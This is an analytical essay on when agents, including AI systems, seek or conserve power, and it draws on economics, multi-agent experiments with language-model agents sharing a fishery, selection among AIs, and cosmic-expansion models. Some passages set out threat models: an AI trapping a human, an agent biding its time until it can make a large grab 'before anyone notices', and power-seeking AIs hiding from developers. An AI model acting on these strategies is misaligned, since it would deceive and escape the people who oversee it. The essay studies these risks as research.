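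An owner with such a rival is no longer fully a sole owner, and the calculation changes again if both can harvest the same stock. But the owner might be able to remove the threat. A secure forest is worth 1,800 units to it, while a threatened one is worth only 1,000, the value of felling everything at once. The owner should therefore be willing to give up as much as 800 units to secure the forest, whether by building a fence or by disabling the rival.

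An impatient owner would pay nothing for this security. If it required a 12 per cent return even when its ownership was secure, it would fell the forest immediately and leave nothing for a rival to take. A more patient owner thus conserves more of the forest and has more reason to seek power over anyone who might take it.

Conservation of this kind is a way of holding power. The owner leaves 400 units of timber standing today because it expects to get more from them later, and it fells them as soon as something else offers a higher return. Even if the forest stood for a thousand years, this would not count as lapse, because the owner would still want the timber.

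Felling the forest isn't necessarily self-defeating either. When a well-informed owner clears it for a solar farm, the owner loses the trees and gains something more useful to it. Depletion causes a net loss of power only if the owner makes a mistake or can't stop itself. In the example, the forest can sustain a harvest of at most 25 units a year. An owner that overestimated this limit by a fifth, and took 30 units a year from a stock of 500, would run out of trees after about fifty years.

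An owner that values the forest for its own sake can behave differently. According to Munro and Sumaila, this value can effectively restrain exploitation even when a small stock is as cheap to harvest as a large one. The forest's existence satisfies one of the owner's final goals, so a better investment elsewhere won't automatically lead it to start felling trees. As with the wooded hill, the forest's survival depends on how much the owner values it and what the owner could gain by clearing it.

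### Subgoals that must not wreck one another

An agent might later need many things besides forests and fish. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that any agent with several things to do has a general reason for restraint. In their example, a baker who wants only one chocolate cake has no use for the oven once the cake is done. But if the baker first has to go out for cocoa powder, they need the oven to be working and the eggs to be unbroken when they get back. An instrumental goal therefore comes with an unstated condition that the agent should not make its other instrumental goals much harder to achieve.

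This limit applies to more things in a restaurant. Suppose a chef's only final goal is the restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it would be foolish to waste ingredients or damage tools that any dish might need. Other chefs work there too, and they need to know where the eggs are. All of them need clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who wants the whole restaurant to succeed leaves these available and cleans a counter when that helps, whereas the usual argument for instrumental convergence implies that each chef would grab as much as possible.

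Wentworth and Lorell then suggest building an AI that has only goals of this limited kind, with no final goal above them. It would avoid interfering with things most agents need, so it would mostly stay out of people's way, whatever their goals were. It would also make its actions predictable and easy to check. They hope this would make it corrigible, which roughly means it would let people correct it or switch it off.

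The idea fits Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model well. Their monument builder lends the mine only steel that the rest of its plan doesn't need, so it already respects a similar limit. But it still digs up the hill, because none of its plans need the hill intact.

One reader of the post on instrumental goals makes a similar point with prices. A singleton with too many robots to plan every movement jointly might set internal prices for iron ore, robot-hours and even permission to pollute. Each part of its plan would then use a resource only where the resource was worth its price. If an egg is worth $2 in today's cake and $3 in tomorrow's breakfasts, it should be saved for breakfast. These prices would stop one project from wasting what another needed. But they would reflect what things were worth to the singleton, so clean air would have a low price if humans were the only ones who needed it.

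Other readers doubted that the restaurant shows how an agent would treat outsiders, because the chefs all work toward the same end. One predicted that an agent with no final goal would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of final goals, and that it would keep the batteries and computers available to others. That reply describes the agent that Wentworth and Lorell hope to build, but doesn't explain why an agent with its own final goal would care whether others could use its batteries.

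An agent that avoids getting in the way may still overlook some of those it affects. One reader recalled a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The others thought this was harmless because no other people were within hundreds of metres, but the reader worried about the squirrels and pigeons. Another reader observed that the limits on a chef do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

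The limits may also be difficult to set. Renovating a restaurant, for example, can stop every chef from cooking for weeks so that the restaurant can serve more customers later. A rule against obstructing anyone's subgoals would forbid this, but an exception for temporary obstruction might allow a great deal of it. One reader feared that hard limits would either paralyse an agent or leave gaps it could exploit. Wentworth and Lorell's side replied that the limits need not be absolute and could work more like property rights, with a price for each intrusion.

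The argument is weakest where an agent has enemies or has already defeated them. In a war, each side has a reason to wreck the other's plans, and bombs usually destroy more than the attacker wants. Another reader objected that the argument fails once any agent has a decisive advantage, because nobody else's goals can then limit what it does. A sole owner is in that position, but it still has reason to protect whatever its later plans might need, which could be a great deal if it doesn't know what those plans will be.

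### Information that nobody can recover

An owner that is unsure of its future needs might keep a wild forest to learn from. Legal Planet's *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep* (2018) argues that biodiversity could be important to an AI whatever its goals. An ecosystem contains information in its DNA, in how that DNA builds organisms, and in how those organisms interact. An AI might, for example, find complex chemical reactions there that it could use elsewhere. The article compares this information with oil, which became far more valuable once people could run engines on it. Data similarly becomes more valuable to an agent as the agent gets better at using it.

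Unlike timber, this information may be impossible to replace. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more "option value". Fraser and colleagues illustrate it with an owner who plans to drain a wetland. The owner may later discover that the wetland was more valuable than it seemed, and restoring it would cost more than keeping it. *Epistle to the Successor*, which addresses a future AI directly, uses the same reasoning to argue for preserving humanity and the biosphere. An AI that expects to learn much more should be slow to destroy something that would be hard to bring back.

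Suppose an owner could clear a forest today for a gain of 100, or wait a year to learn whether the living forest contains information worth 1,000 to the owner. There is a 5 per cent chance that it does. If so, the owner keeps the forest, and otherwise clears it for the same gain of 100. Waiting yields 145 on average, or about 142 after a year's discount at 2 per cent, so it is better than clearing the forest now. But in 95 cases out of 100 the owner clears it a year later, so the option value usually only delays the loss of the forest.

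The owner might also record the information before it clears the land. Suppose a scan reduces the owner's payoff by 5 and preserves a fraction f of the forest's possible value as information. Scanning and clearing today is then worth 95 + 49f, which is better than waiting if f is greater than about 0.96. The forest therefore survives the year only if the owner can't make a scan that complete.

A reader in the discussion of *The Value of Preserving Reality* imagines an extreme case in which a godlike AI could survey the human race atom by atom, then replace it with something that produced less entropy and so used up less of the universe's useful energy. The AI would keep the information and save energy that, once used, it could never get back. Another participant replies that much of humanity's information might survive even if an AI spared only part of what exists. This gives some reason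 to expect an AI to keep a sample, but it doesn't protect everyone outside the sample.

*AI Needs Us?* argues, however, that human society is likely to be too complex for such a substitute. To learn how people would react to something new, an AI might have to simulate their whole world in full detail, and the simulated people might themselves be able to suffer and die. Simulating on that scale could use more resources than leaving the original society alone, which matters to any agent that wants the information. The possible suffering and death would matter only to an agent that cares about the people it simulates.

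A recording is also limited by its maker's choice of what to record. A list of every gene in a forest might not reveal how the trees would respond to a disease that doesn't exist yet. An owner that expected such questions would do better to keep some of the forest alive. It would have less reason to keep all of it, since a second hectare of similar trees usually adds less information than the first. The owner would keep each further hectare only if it were worth more as a source of information than as the site of a solar farm or a laboratory.

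## Several agents competing for the same resources

Competition gives an agent new reasons to seek power. A forest owner with a rival, for example, has reason to fell the trees early, before the rival can take them, and to seek power over the rival. But competitors can also see what the agent is doing and try to stop it.

### When one agent's power costs another's

Power doesn't have to be scarce. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would agree to any other toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. In his view, power becomes at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and stop giving way, because one person can then get their choice only if nobody else can prevent it. He leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power will also want to take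 it from others.

Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, studied the opposite extreme, constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. They define a player's power as the best reward it could get, averaged over its possible goals, if the other players kept their current strategies. They prove that the players' powers add up to at least the constant total, and that the sum equals this total only when every player is already making its best reply to the others (a Nash equilibrium).

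In a simple coin game, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a prize of 1 if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the matcher can be sure of winning by carrying on, and the other player could be sure of winning by switching to tails. Each therefore has power 1, for a total of 2, although there is only one prize. If both show heads 60 per cent of the time, each could win with probability 0.6 by exploiting the other's preference for heads, so the total is 1.2. If both choose at random with even odds, neither can exploit the other, so each wins with probability 0.5 and the total falls to 1.

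Much of the power that unskilled rivals have over each other is thus the ability to exploit mistakes, and it disappears as they improve. One commenter found this obvious, since a player who improves leaves the others less to gain. Turner replied that it had surprised him because he had expected total power to stay constant regardless of skill. The theorem covers only players whose interests are completely opposed, while most real rivals' interests are only partly opposed. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that total power is greatest when players have identical rewards.

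### Two agents in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, report experiments on these intermediate cases. Two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, move around a small grid, and each agent's reward at every step depends on both agents' positions. Harris and Suo first compute the human's best policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions, while the AI moves at random. They then freeze the human's policy and compute the AI's best policy against it. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns.

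They compute each agent's power at every pair of positions by averaging over many pairs of reward functions, much as Turner and colleagues did for a single agent. They summarise the results with two correlations. The correlation between the agents' rewards measures how similar their final goals are, from 0 if the goals are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The correlation between their powers is positive if the pairs of positions that give one agent more power tend to give the other more, and negative if they tend to give the other less.

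On a grid of nine cells, agents with identical goals have identical powers. The human has slightly more power when the AI is in the centre and the human in a corner than the other way round, because the AI makes better use of the freedom. When the goals are unrelated, the correlation between the agents' powers falls to about −0.5, and the human has more power when the AI is stuck in a corner. The correlation reaches zero only when the two agents get identical rewards in about a fifth of the draws and unrelated rewards in the rest. Agents that have nothing against each other's final goals still tend to want each other to have fewer options, a pattern called "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

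This is less general than it sounds. In these runs the agents could occupy the same cell, and neither could block the other. They conflicted because every move by the AI changed all the rewards within the human's reach, and the human could not revise its policy in response. The AI's own power hardly depended on the human's position. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, the AI's movements would not have affected the human.

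Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a 31-cell maze, kept their goals unrelated, and varied how patient the agents were and whether they could share a cell. The table gives the correlation between the agents' powers.

| Discount factor γ | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking makes short-sighted agents less opposed, since neither wants to be next to the other and both gain by keeping apart. It makes far-sighted agents more opposed, because the maze has a dead-end corridor and a far-sighted AI has the most power when it can shut the human inside. Evidence of this option appears abruptly once γ is somewhere above 0.9. To trap the human, the AI would have to stay at the corridor's entrance and give up its own freedom to move, so it may value being able to trap the human more than doing so.

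A longer horizon therefore doesn't make rivals more hostile in every setting. Patient agents are less opposed than impatient ones when neither agent can block the other, and equally opposed when they can. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as a set of examples, and found that the results depend fairly strongly on how the AI moves while the human is learning. One reader asked about two agents that want the same house built but can't see into each other's minds. Each might protect itself in case the other proved unreliable, and they could end up fighting over materials. Harris replied that the model has little bearing on this case, because its AI knows the human's policy perfectly.

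### Forty, thirty-five and twenty-five

Unlike the human in the maze, competing agents may be able to fight back. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, hold 40, 35 and 25 units of some resource, and the side with more units wins any fight. If A takes 5 from C, the holdings become 45, 35 and 20. B and C together still have more than A, with 55, and they now have reason to combine because C wants its 5 units back and B can see that it may be next. If they win and leave A with 30, A has lost 10 by trying to gain 5. A would have kept its 45 if B and C couldn't have acted together, so this loss results from provoked resistance in the strict sense.

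Suppose A holds 40 units of a resource, B holds 35 and C holds 25. If A takes 15 from C, A has 55 and the other two have only 45 between them, so A can go on taking. Taking 10 would leave the two sides equal. Seeking power can therefore defeat itself if A takes less than 10, because B and C together still hold more than A, but it can entrench A's position if A takes more.

If A is careful, it will avoid the small grab and either stay at 40 or wait until it can take more than 10 units at once, preferably before anyone notices. Three grabs of 5 would also bring it to 55, but only if B and C did nothing after the first. A's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when it can make a large grab.

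How far ahead A looks affects how long it waits. Suppose A holds 40 units, values every unit equally, and would be left with 20 permanently if it tried to take 15 more and failed. If A considers only the 55 units it would hold after succeeding, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success q satisfies 55q + 20(1 − q) > 40, or q above about 57 per cent. If A also foresees that 55 units would let it take everything else, success is worth 100 and q need only be above 25 per cent, so looking further ahead makes the gamble more attractive here. An agent with no use for more than 40 units would gain only security from winning, and might not gamble at all.

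B's horizon matters too, because B could join A in attacking C and share C's 25 units. If they split the units equally, A has 52.5 and B has 47.5, and A can then defeat B. To be safe, B would need at least 15 of the 25. A short-sighted B would accept the equal split, while a far-sighted B would protect C unless A offered it at least 15. Even if B sides with C, their coalition may fail, since they must trust each other and each would prefer the other to do the fighting.

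Scholars of international relations disagree about how often such coalitions succeed. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states care most about keeping their position and tend to combine against any state that grows too strong, so a sensible state stops short of dominance. John Mearsheimer replied in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that threatened states often leave the fighting to one another, that coalitions form slowly, and that a state is safest when it dominates its region. Both think states seek power to survive, so their dispute is largely about where the threshold lies and how easily a state can cross it. Mearsheimer counts the United States as the only modern state to have dominated its region, while Napoleonic France, imperial Japan, and Germany under the Kaiser and Hitler tried and failed. That record supports Waltz at least as well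 as Mearsheimer, because the United States succeeded in a hemisphere with no other great power to lead a coalition.

### Fishing from the same lake

Rivals can also ruin what they compete for without fighting. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see and discuss them all. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. The agents can sustain a catch of 10 tons each a month, and a run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a shared river.

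Agents that share a stock must be more patient than a sole owner to avoid overfishing it. Suppose the lake is full and one agent takes 5 tons more than its share. Only 45 tons remain, and they grow to 90. If the agents keep the stock at that level, they can catch 45 tons a month instead of 50, so each catches 1 ton less every month from then on. If the fishing went on indefinitely, the extra 5 tons would outweigh this loss for any agent with a monthly discount factor γ below 5/6. A sole owner would lose all 5 tons a month and so would overfish only if γ were below 1/2.

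Patience doesn't always deter overfishing, because an agent can still gain from it if the others help repair the damage. If all five agents cut their catches for one month to refill the lake, each gives up 2 tons. The overfisher has then gained 5 tons and lost 2, so it comes out ahead however patient it is.

Piatti and colleagues gave their agents instructions that encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. They tested fifteen models, and newer ones have since replaced them all. The table shows the results for six of the fifteen, averaged over the three versions.

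| Model | Runs in which the stock lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Share of the largest sustainable catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 | 17% |

Several smaller models never kept a stock going beyond the first month. Piatti and colleagues then added a warning to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount, an idea drawn from the familiar moral question "What if everybody did that?" With this hint, groups survived about four months longer on average. When the researchers removed conversation from the runs of the four best models in the table, overuse rose by about 22 per cent. More than half of what those agents had said to each other was negotiation, and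 in most conversations they agreed on a limit that the stock could sustain.

Poor foresight explains these collapses better than a desire for power does. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30 per cent of the time, and the models that did so more often also survived longer in the simulation. The hint worked without forbidding greed, but it also told the agents the sustainable amount. It may have helped as much by sparing them the calculation as by making them think about everyone else.

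GovSim tested rivalry more directly by adding a selfish agent. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months, and then a newcomer joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In one run that went well, the newcomer caught a lot at first and then cut back after the others objected. GovSim doesn't let agents fine or exclude anyone, so the others could complain or catch more themselves, but they couldn't form a coalition to disarm the newcomer.

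### What newer models do with a shared stock

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the fishing experiment and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. It found that large models could sustain the lake with or without the hint about everyone's behaviour, while smaller ones failed without it. It also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that strong models can lead weak ones to behave more like them. The evidence is thin, with three runs for each repeated experiment and five for each new one, but it suggests that a few far-sighted agents may improve a group even without formal authority over it.

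Outcomes are harder to predict when agents have unequal authority. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, in groups where one agent may be a boss over workers or a king over peasants. In GovSim, models that scored well on tests of the relevant arithmetic generally made the shared stock last longer. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o and o3 reasoned accurately and survived well, but o4-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had shorter survival times despite nearly perfect scores on several of the tests. An agent may therefore know how much a group can safely take and still fail to keep the group within that limit.

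*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let agents govern themselves in a variant of GovSim. In one of its games, with the models reasoning before they acted, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted an average of 10.8 rounds, with an efficiency of 62 per cent. Groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents lasted 2.8 rounds, with an efficiency of 19 per cent, although they divided their catch more equally than any other model's groups. None of the eight models averaged more than 1.6 survivors. Groups of newer models thus still collapsed, but the figures don't show whether models have improved since 2024, because the rules differ from those of GovSim.

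In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents share a renewable reserve of electricity. Each aims to keep its own supply running, and nobody tells it to preserve the reserve. The study tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and used a computed central plan to check whether the reserve could have lasted. The paper describes the outcome as "self-defeating over-appropriation" and attributes it to poor coordination, so the agents did not need to seek dominance to damage their own supply.

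People sometimes do better by giving one another limited power. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others, who found that groups can sustain a shared resource by devising their own rules, institutions and ways of monitoring one another. A fisherman who helps appoint a warden gives up some freedom to overfish and gains some control over everyone else's catch. If the lake's fish stock would otherwise collapse, all the fishermen can have more power in ten years than they would without a warden. An agent with a long horizon may therefore both seek power over its rivals and accept their power over it, in order to have more power later.

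### Selection among AIs

The agents discussed so far seek power because they have a reason to. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could produce power-seeking AIs even if most AIs started with no such reason. Natural selection needs only variation, a way for traits to pass from one generation to the next, and some traits that spread faster than others. AI systems vary, and developers build new ones by copying and adjusting those that succeed. Companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals will adopt whatever system gives them an advantage, so Hendrycks expects AIs that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power to spread at the expense of more restrained ones.

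Systems that seek power can become common through a small advantage in how fast they multiply, if the advantage lasts. Suppose 1 per cent of AI systems seek power, and these systems multiply 10 per cent more than the rest in each generation. After about 48 generations, they make up half of the total. This can happen without any individual system changing its goals, and even if most systems stop seeking power once they have finished their tasks.

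Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this argument overlooks the fact that people do the selecting. They compare the development of AI to domestication, which intelligent planners direct, and they think it need not favour selfish traits. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and they can likewise choose AIs that are docile and obedient. Even in a ruthless market, a company has little use for a product that works against it. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger.

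How well domestication works depends on whether people can detect power-seeking. In the example, developers would reverse the trend if they withdrew more than about 9 per cent of the power-seeking systems in each generation, because that would outweigh those systems' 10 per cent advantage. But if developers catch only the systems that seek power openly, those that conceal it keep multiplying. Buyers may also reward some kinds of power-seeking, such as winning customers or controlling more of a firm's data, if they share the profits. Hendrycks's argument is therefore much stronger where harmful systems are hard to recognise, profitable to keep or too expensive to replace.

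Selection also favors whatever succeeds now, even if it leads to collapse later. In the fishing example, the agent that takes 5 extra tons catches more than any other agent on the lake, even if every agent, including that one, catches less over the year than it could have. If the agent with the largest catch is the one that gets copied, overfishing will spread until the stock fails. Restrained groups could still win in the long run if there were many separate lakes and their members replaced the groups that collapsed, but a single lake has no other group to replace the one that collapses.

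## Civilisations expanding over cosmic time

Unlike agents that overfish a single lake, civilisations that can cross space will have another star to move on to for billions of years. Economists, physicists and philosophers have worked out what such civilisations might do, often to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Two of their models have nearly opposite results. In one, colonists race each other across space and burn up whatever they can use quickly. In the other, a civilisation secures a vast territory and then does almost nothing for a trillion years.

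### A race for empty oases

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson imagines colonists spreading through space in craft he calls seeds. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star with useful material around it, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. The first seed to reach an oasis gets it, because nobody can enforce a claim to a place they have not reached. Each colony makes its own decisions, and values vary enough between colonies that they try different strategies.

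Much depends on how long a colony grows before it launches seeds. Suppose each flight covers 10 light-years at half the speed of light, taking 20 years, and one seed in ten survives.

| Colony launches after | Seeds it can afford | Average survivors | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 | 0.5 | 33% of light speed |
| 40 years | 10 | 1 | 17% of light speed |
| 100 years | 40 | 4 | 8% of light speed |

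Colonies that wait 100 years have four successors each, but advance at half the speed of those that wait 40 years. Colonies that launch after 10 years are the fastest, but they die out because too few of their seeds survive to replace them.

Any lineage that averages more than one successful seed per oasis can give up the surplus for speed, by launching earlier or flying farther, and still keep up its numbers. Its descendants then take the empty oases before slower colonists arrive. Hanson shows that the frontier is stable only when no surplus is left, so that on average just one seed from each oasis founds a new colony.

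Colonists also devote a lot of resources to making their seeds tougher. If only one in a trillion ordinary seeds would survive, halving the death rate per light-year would raise the odds to one in a million, so a colony should be willing to put up to a million times as many resources into each seed.

A coordinated civilisation could let the colony in the table grow for 100 years, launch 10 seeds, and keep three quarters of its resources for other purposes. In a race, these seeds would arrive 60 years after those of a colony that launched at 40 years, and the lineage would fall another 60 years behind with every generation.

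This waste occurs because colonists neglect what would stay behind as the wave of colonisation moves on, not because they are impatient. Hanson finds that once the wave has settled into a steady pattern, colonists are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with it. They neglect only what would stay behind, so a longer horizon would not make them conserve it. Winning doesn't make a frontier lineage richer either, since each colony on average leaves one successor in much the same position as itself.

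The race consumes only resources that support fast growth. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. Colonists in a hurry might leave a star shining, for example, because collecting most of its light would take too long. Slower colonists with different values might later use what the first wave left. Hanson thinks that neglecting these later waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his model.

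### Whether the fire burns itself out

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarises Haqq-Misra and Baum's suggestion that civilisations may collapse if they expand too quickly, while sustainable ones expand slowly or not at all.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that this confuses population growth within one civilisation with the spread of many colonies across a galaxy. Early human tribes may have fought over scarce food, but depletion could limit the world's population only after people had settled all the best land they could reach on foot. The paper also asks why a civilisation that reached its limits would collapse for good instead of growing more slowly, and why this would happen to every colony of every species.

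The objection fits Hanson's model, in which every colony can exhaust its oasis while the wave of colonisation moves on. Depletion would stop the wave only if colonies ran out of resources before launching enough seeds to replace themselves.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, expected selection to favour peaceful civilisations instead. They argued that aggressive ones would destroy themselves with their weapons before colonising much of the galaxy. But they acknowledged that nearly every state and individual in a surviving civilisation would have to be peaceful, and one aggressive civilisation that survived could still start a race.

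*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests that expanding slowly and inconspicuously may be the rational way to grow sustainably. That is plausible for a civilisation without competitors, but in Hanson's race, a slow civilisation would find the best oases already taken.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider a civilisation that has secured its territory and wants to do as much computation as possible. They think computation would help with nearly any goal, whether the civilisation values knowledge or happy minds. They suggest that such a civilisation would aestivate, the zoological term for sleeping through a hot summer.

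A computer can in principle avoid losing energy in most of its steps by making them reversible. But errors still occur, and correcting them eventually means erasing bits. Erasing one bit takes at least

E = kT ln 2

joules, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is a physical constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³. The radiation that fills space now has a temperature of about 3 kelvins, at which one joule can erase about 3.5 × 10²² bits. As the universe expands, this background cools, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a permanent minimum near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. The same joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

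Because the background temperature has a minimum, the civilisation eventually has a reason to stop waiting. If the background kept cooling forever, waiting a little longer might always be better, and the civilisation would never use its resources.

Sandberg and colleagues expect a smaller gain in practice. In a scenario they consider more realistic, the civilisation works at about 10⁻⁸ kelvins, which the background will reach in about 270 billion years. By the formula above, each joule would then allow about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

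With the full gain, converting just the Earth's mass entirely into energy would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. A civilisation with limited goals might therefore stay at home and wait. Sandberg and colleagues consider this risky because more expansive civilisations may exist. They expect an ambitious civilisation to expand first and leave machines on guard while it sleeps. These machines would stop latecomers from wasting the territory's resources, for example by preventing them from launching self-copying probes. They would also stop parts of the civilisation from waking early.

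Such a civilisation saves its resources but does not give up power. It can even let the stars burn, since an average star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime, a negligible loss if the civilisation can later turn the remaining mass into energy.

An impatient civilisation might also be willing to wait, because it could switch itself off and experience a trillion years as an instant. But this wouldn't reduce the risk of losing everything in the meantime. If the full gain is available, waiting gives more computation on average as long as the yearly risk of losing the whole stock is below about 1 in 20 billion. At that risk, the civilisation would have only 1 chance in 10³⁰ of lasting until the end. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 trillion.

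Sandberg and colleagues point out that a system that keeps adding backups, even very slowly, can in principle have some chance of lasting for ever, although proton decay and other physical limits would eventually prevent this.

### Working while it is still warm

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the civilisation has no reason to sleep, because the resource it uses up is negentropy, and one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any temperature. Negentropy measures how far a system is from the disordered state in which nothing more can be extracted from it.

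Suppose the civilisation owns a hot rock and a cold one. It can power its bit erasures with an engine that runs on the heat flowing between them, and put the waste heat into the colder rock instead of into space. The number of bits it can erase this way depends only on the rocks, so it gains nothing by waiting for space to cool. Today's universe is full of such temperature differences, and a civilisation can use them without giving up any later reward. It loses by acting early only if it releases waste heat into the background while the background is still warm.

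Waiting does pay once everything the civilisation owns is at the same temperature and only space is colder. For a store with a constant heat capacity, the number of possible erasures is then proportional to

r − 1 − ln r,

where r is the store's temperature divided by that of the background. If the store is at 100 kelvins and the background at 10, r is 10 and the result is 6.7. If the civilisation waits until the background is at 1 kelvin, r is 100 and the result is 94.4, about 14 times as much. A civilisation that starts at 10 kelvins and then uses each small further drop as it comes gets almost nothing beyond its first 6.7.

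Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, the civilisation could avoid waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in a container and using it as another store. It could repeat this as long as it had access to more matter. It would need to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. The cooling of space therefore gives it another reason to take matter, even cold, inert matter that would otherwise be useless.

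The objection removes most of the reason to save resources but strengthens the reason to acquire them. Bennett and colleagues say that a more realistic model of the universe might also remove the incentive to wait for the last, cold stage. They also point out that faster computation wastes more energy through a kind of friction, while slower computation leaves more time for errors. A civilisation short of negentropy might therefore work slowly, but it would have no reason to stop.

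### How much a patient agent needs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the level of ability at which it is only a matter of time before a civilisation owns a large part of the universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, a set of abilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton with those abilities could take over much of the accessible universe. A wise singleton is one that is patient and careful about dangers to its existence.

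The threshold seems to be low. Human intelligence would be enough, and so would some skill sets that are strong in only a few narrow areas. By the summary's figures, the potential gain is at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ human lives as software.

So little ability might be enough because even a singleton that learns very slowly could improve a great deal over time. If its abilities improve by only 0.01 per cent a year, they double about every 7,000 years, and so about 144 times in a million years, unless something limits them. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation can reach more of the universe if it sets out earlier, but a million years is brief compared with the roughly 100 billion years before cosmic expansion separates typical clusters of galaxies.

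The definition depends heavily on the agent being wise and having no rivals. If the slow learner also had a 0.01 per cent chance of destroying itself each year, it would almost certainly not last a million years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to reduce the annual risk to about 1 in 1.4 million. A rival that improved by 1 per cent a year would make the same million years of progress in about 10,000 years.

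Humanity may therefore be intelligent enough to pass the threshold but still not be on course to control the universe, because it is neither a singleton nor especially careful. An agent that meets the conditions has little reason to take risks to grow faster.

### Holding what one reaches

Hanson's colonists race partly because nobody can reserve an empty oasis. He ignores any differences in how hard settled oases are to defend. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation can keep what it has taken, and accept that their hypothesis fails if it can't. Defenders have the advantage of local materials, but attackers can draw on an ever larger area as the call for reinforcements spreads. Two evenly matched civilisations might deter each other by threatening to destroy their own resources, so that an invader would gain nothing. Eventually the expansion of space could separate them for good.

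However, easy defence would not end the race, because being first would be worth even more if nobody could ever dislodge the first arrival. The two models could therefore describe successive stages, in which colonists race while empty oases remain and the survivors save resources once everyone's borders are secure. This would require colonists behind the frontier to stop wanting to catch up with it.

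The resources needed for speed determine how much a more restrained civilisation loses. Suppose two civilisations start at the same time from different stars, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one moves at half the speed of the other, it gets a sphere with a radius of two thirds of the distance between the stars. If it moves at 99 per cent of the other's speed, the radius is about 50 times that distance. A civilisation that could get close to top speed using only part of its resources could therefore save the rest and still claim a large region, provided its own colonists didn't break away and race ahead.

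The models also make opposite assumptions about the stability of goals. Hanson's selection argument depends on colonists' values varying, so that some eventually choose speed over everything else. An aestivating civilisation must keep to its plan for a trillion years, even in colonies that have lost contact with one another. Sandberg and colleagues think that decisions made before launch could last, especially if the civilisation builds in a way to enforce them. Hanson (2008) writes that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or conserve them depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

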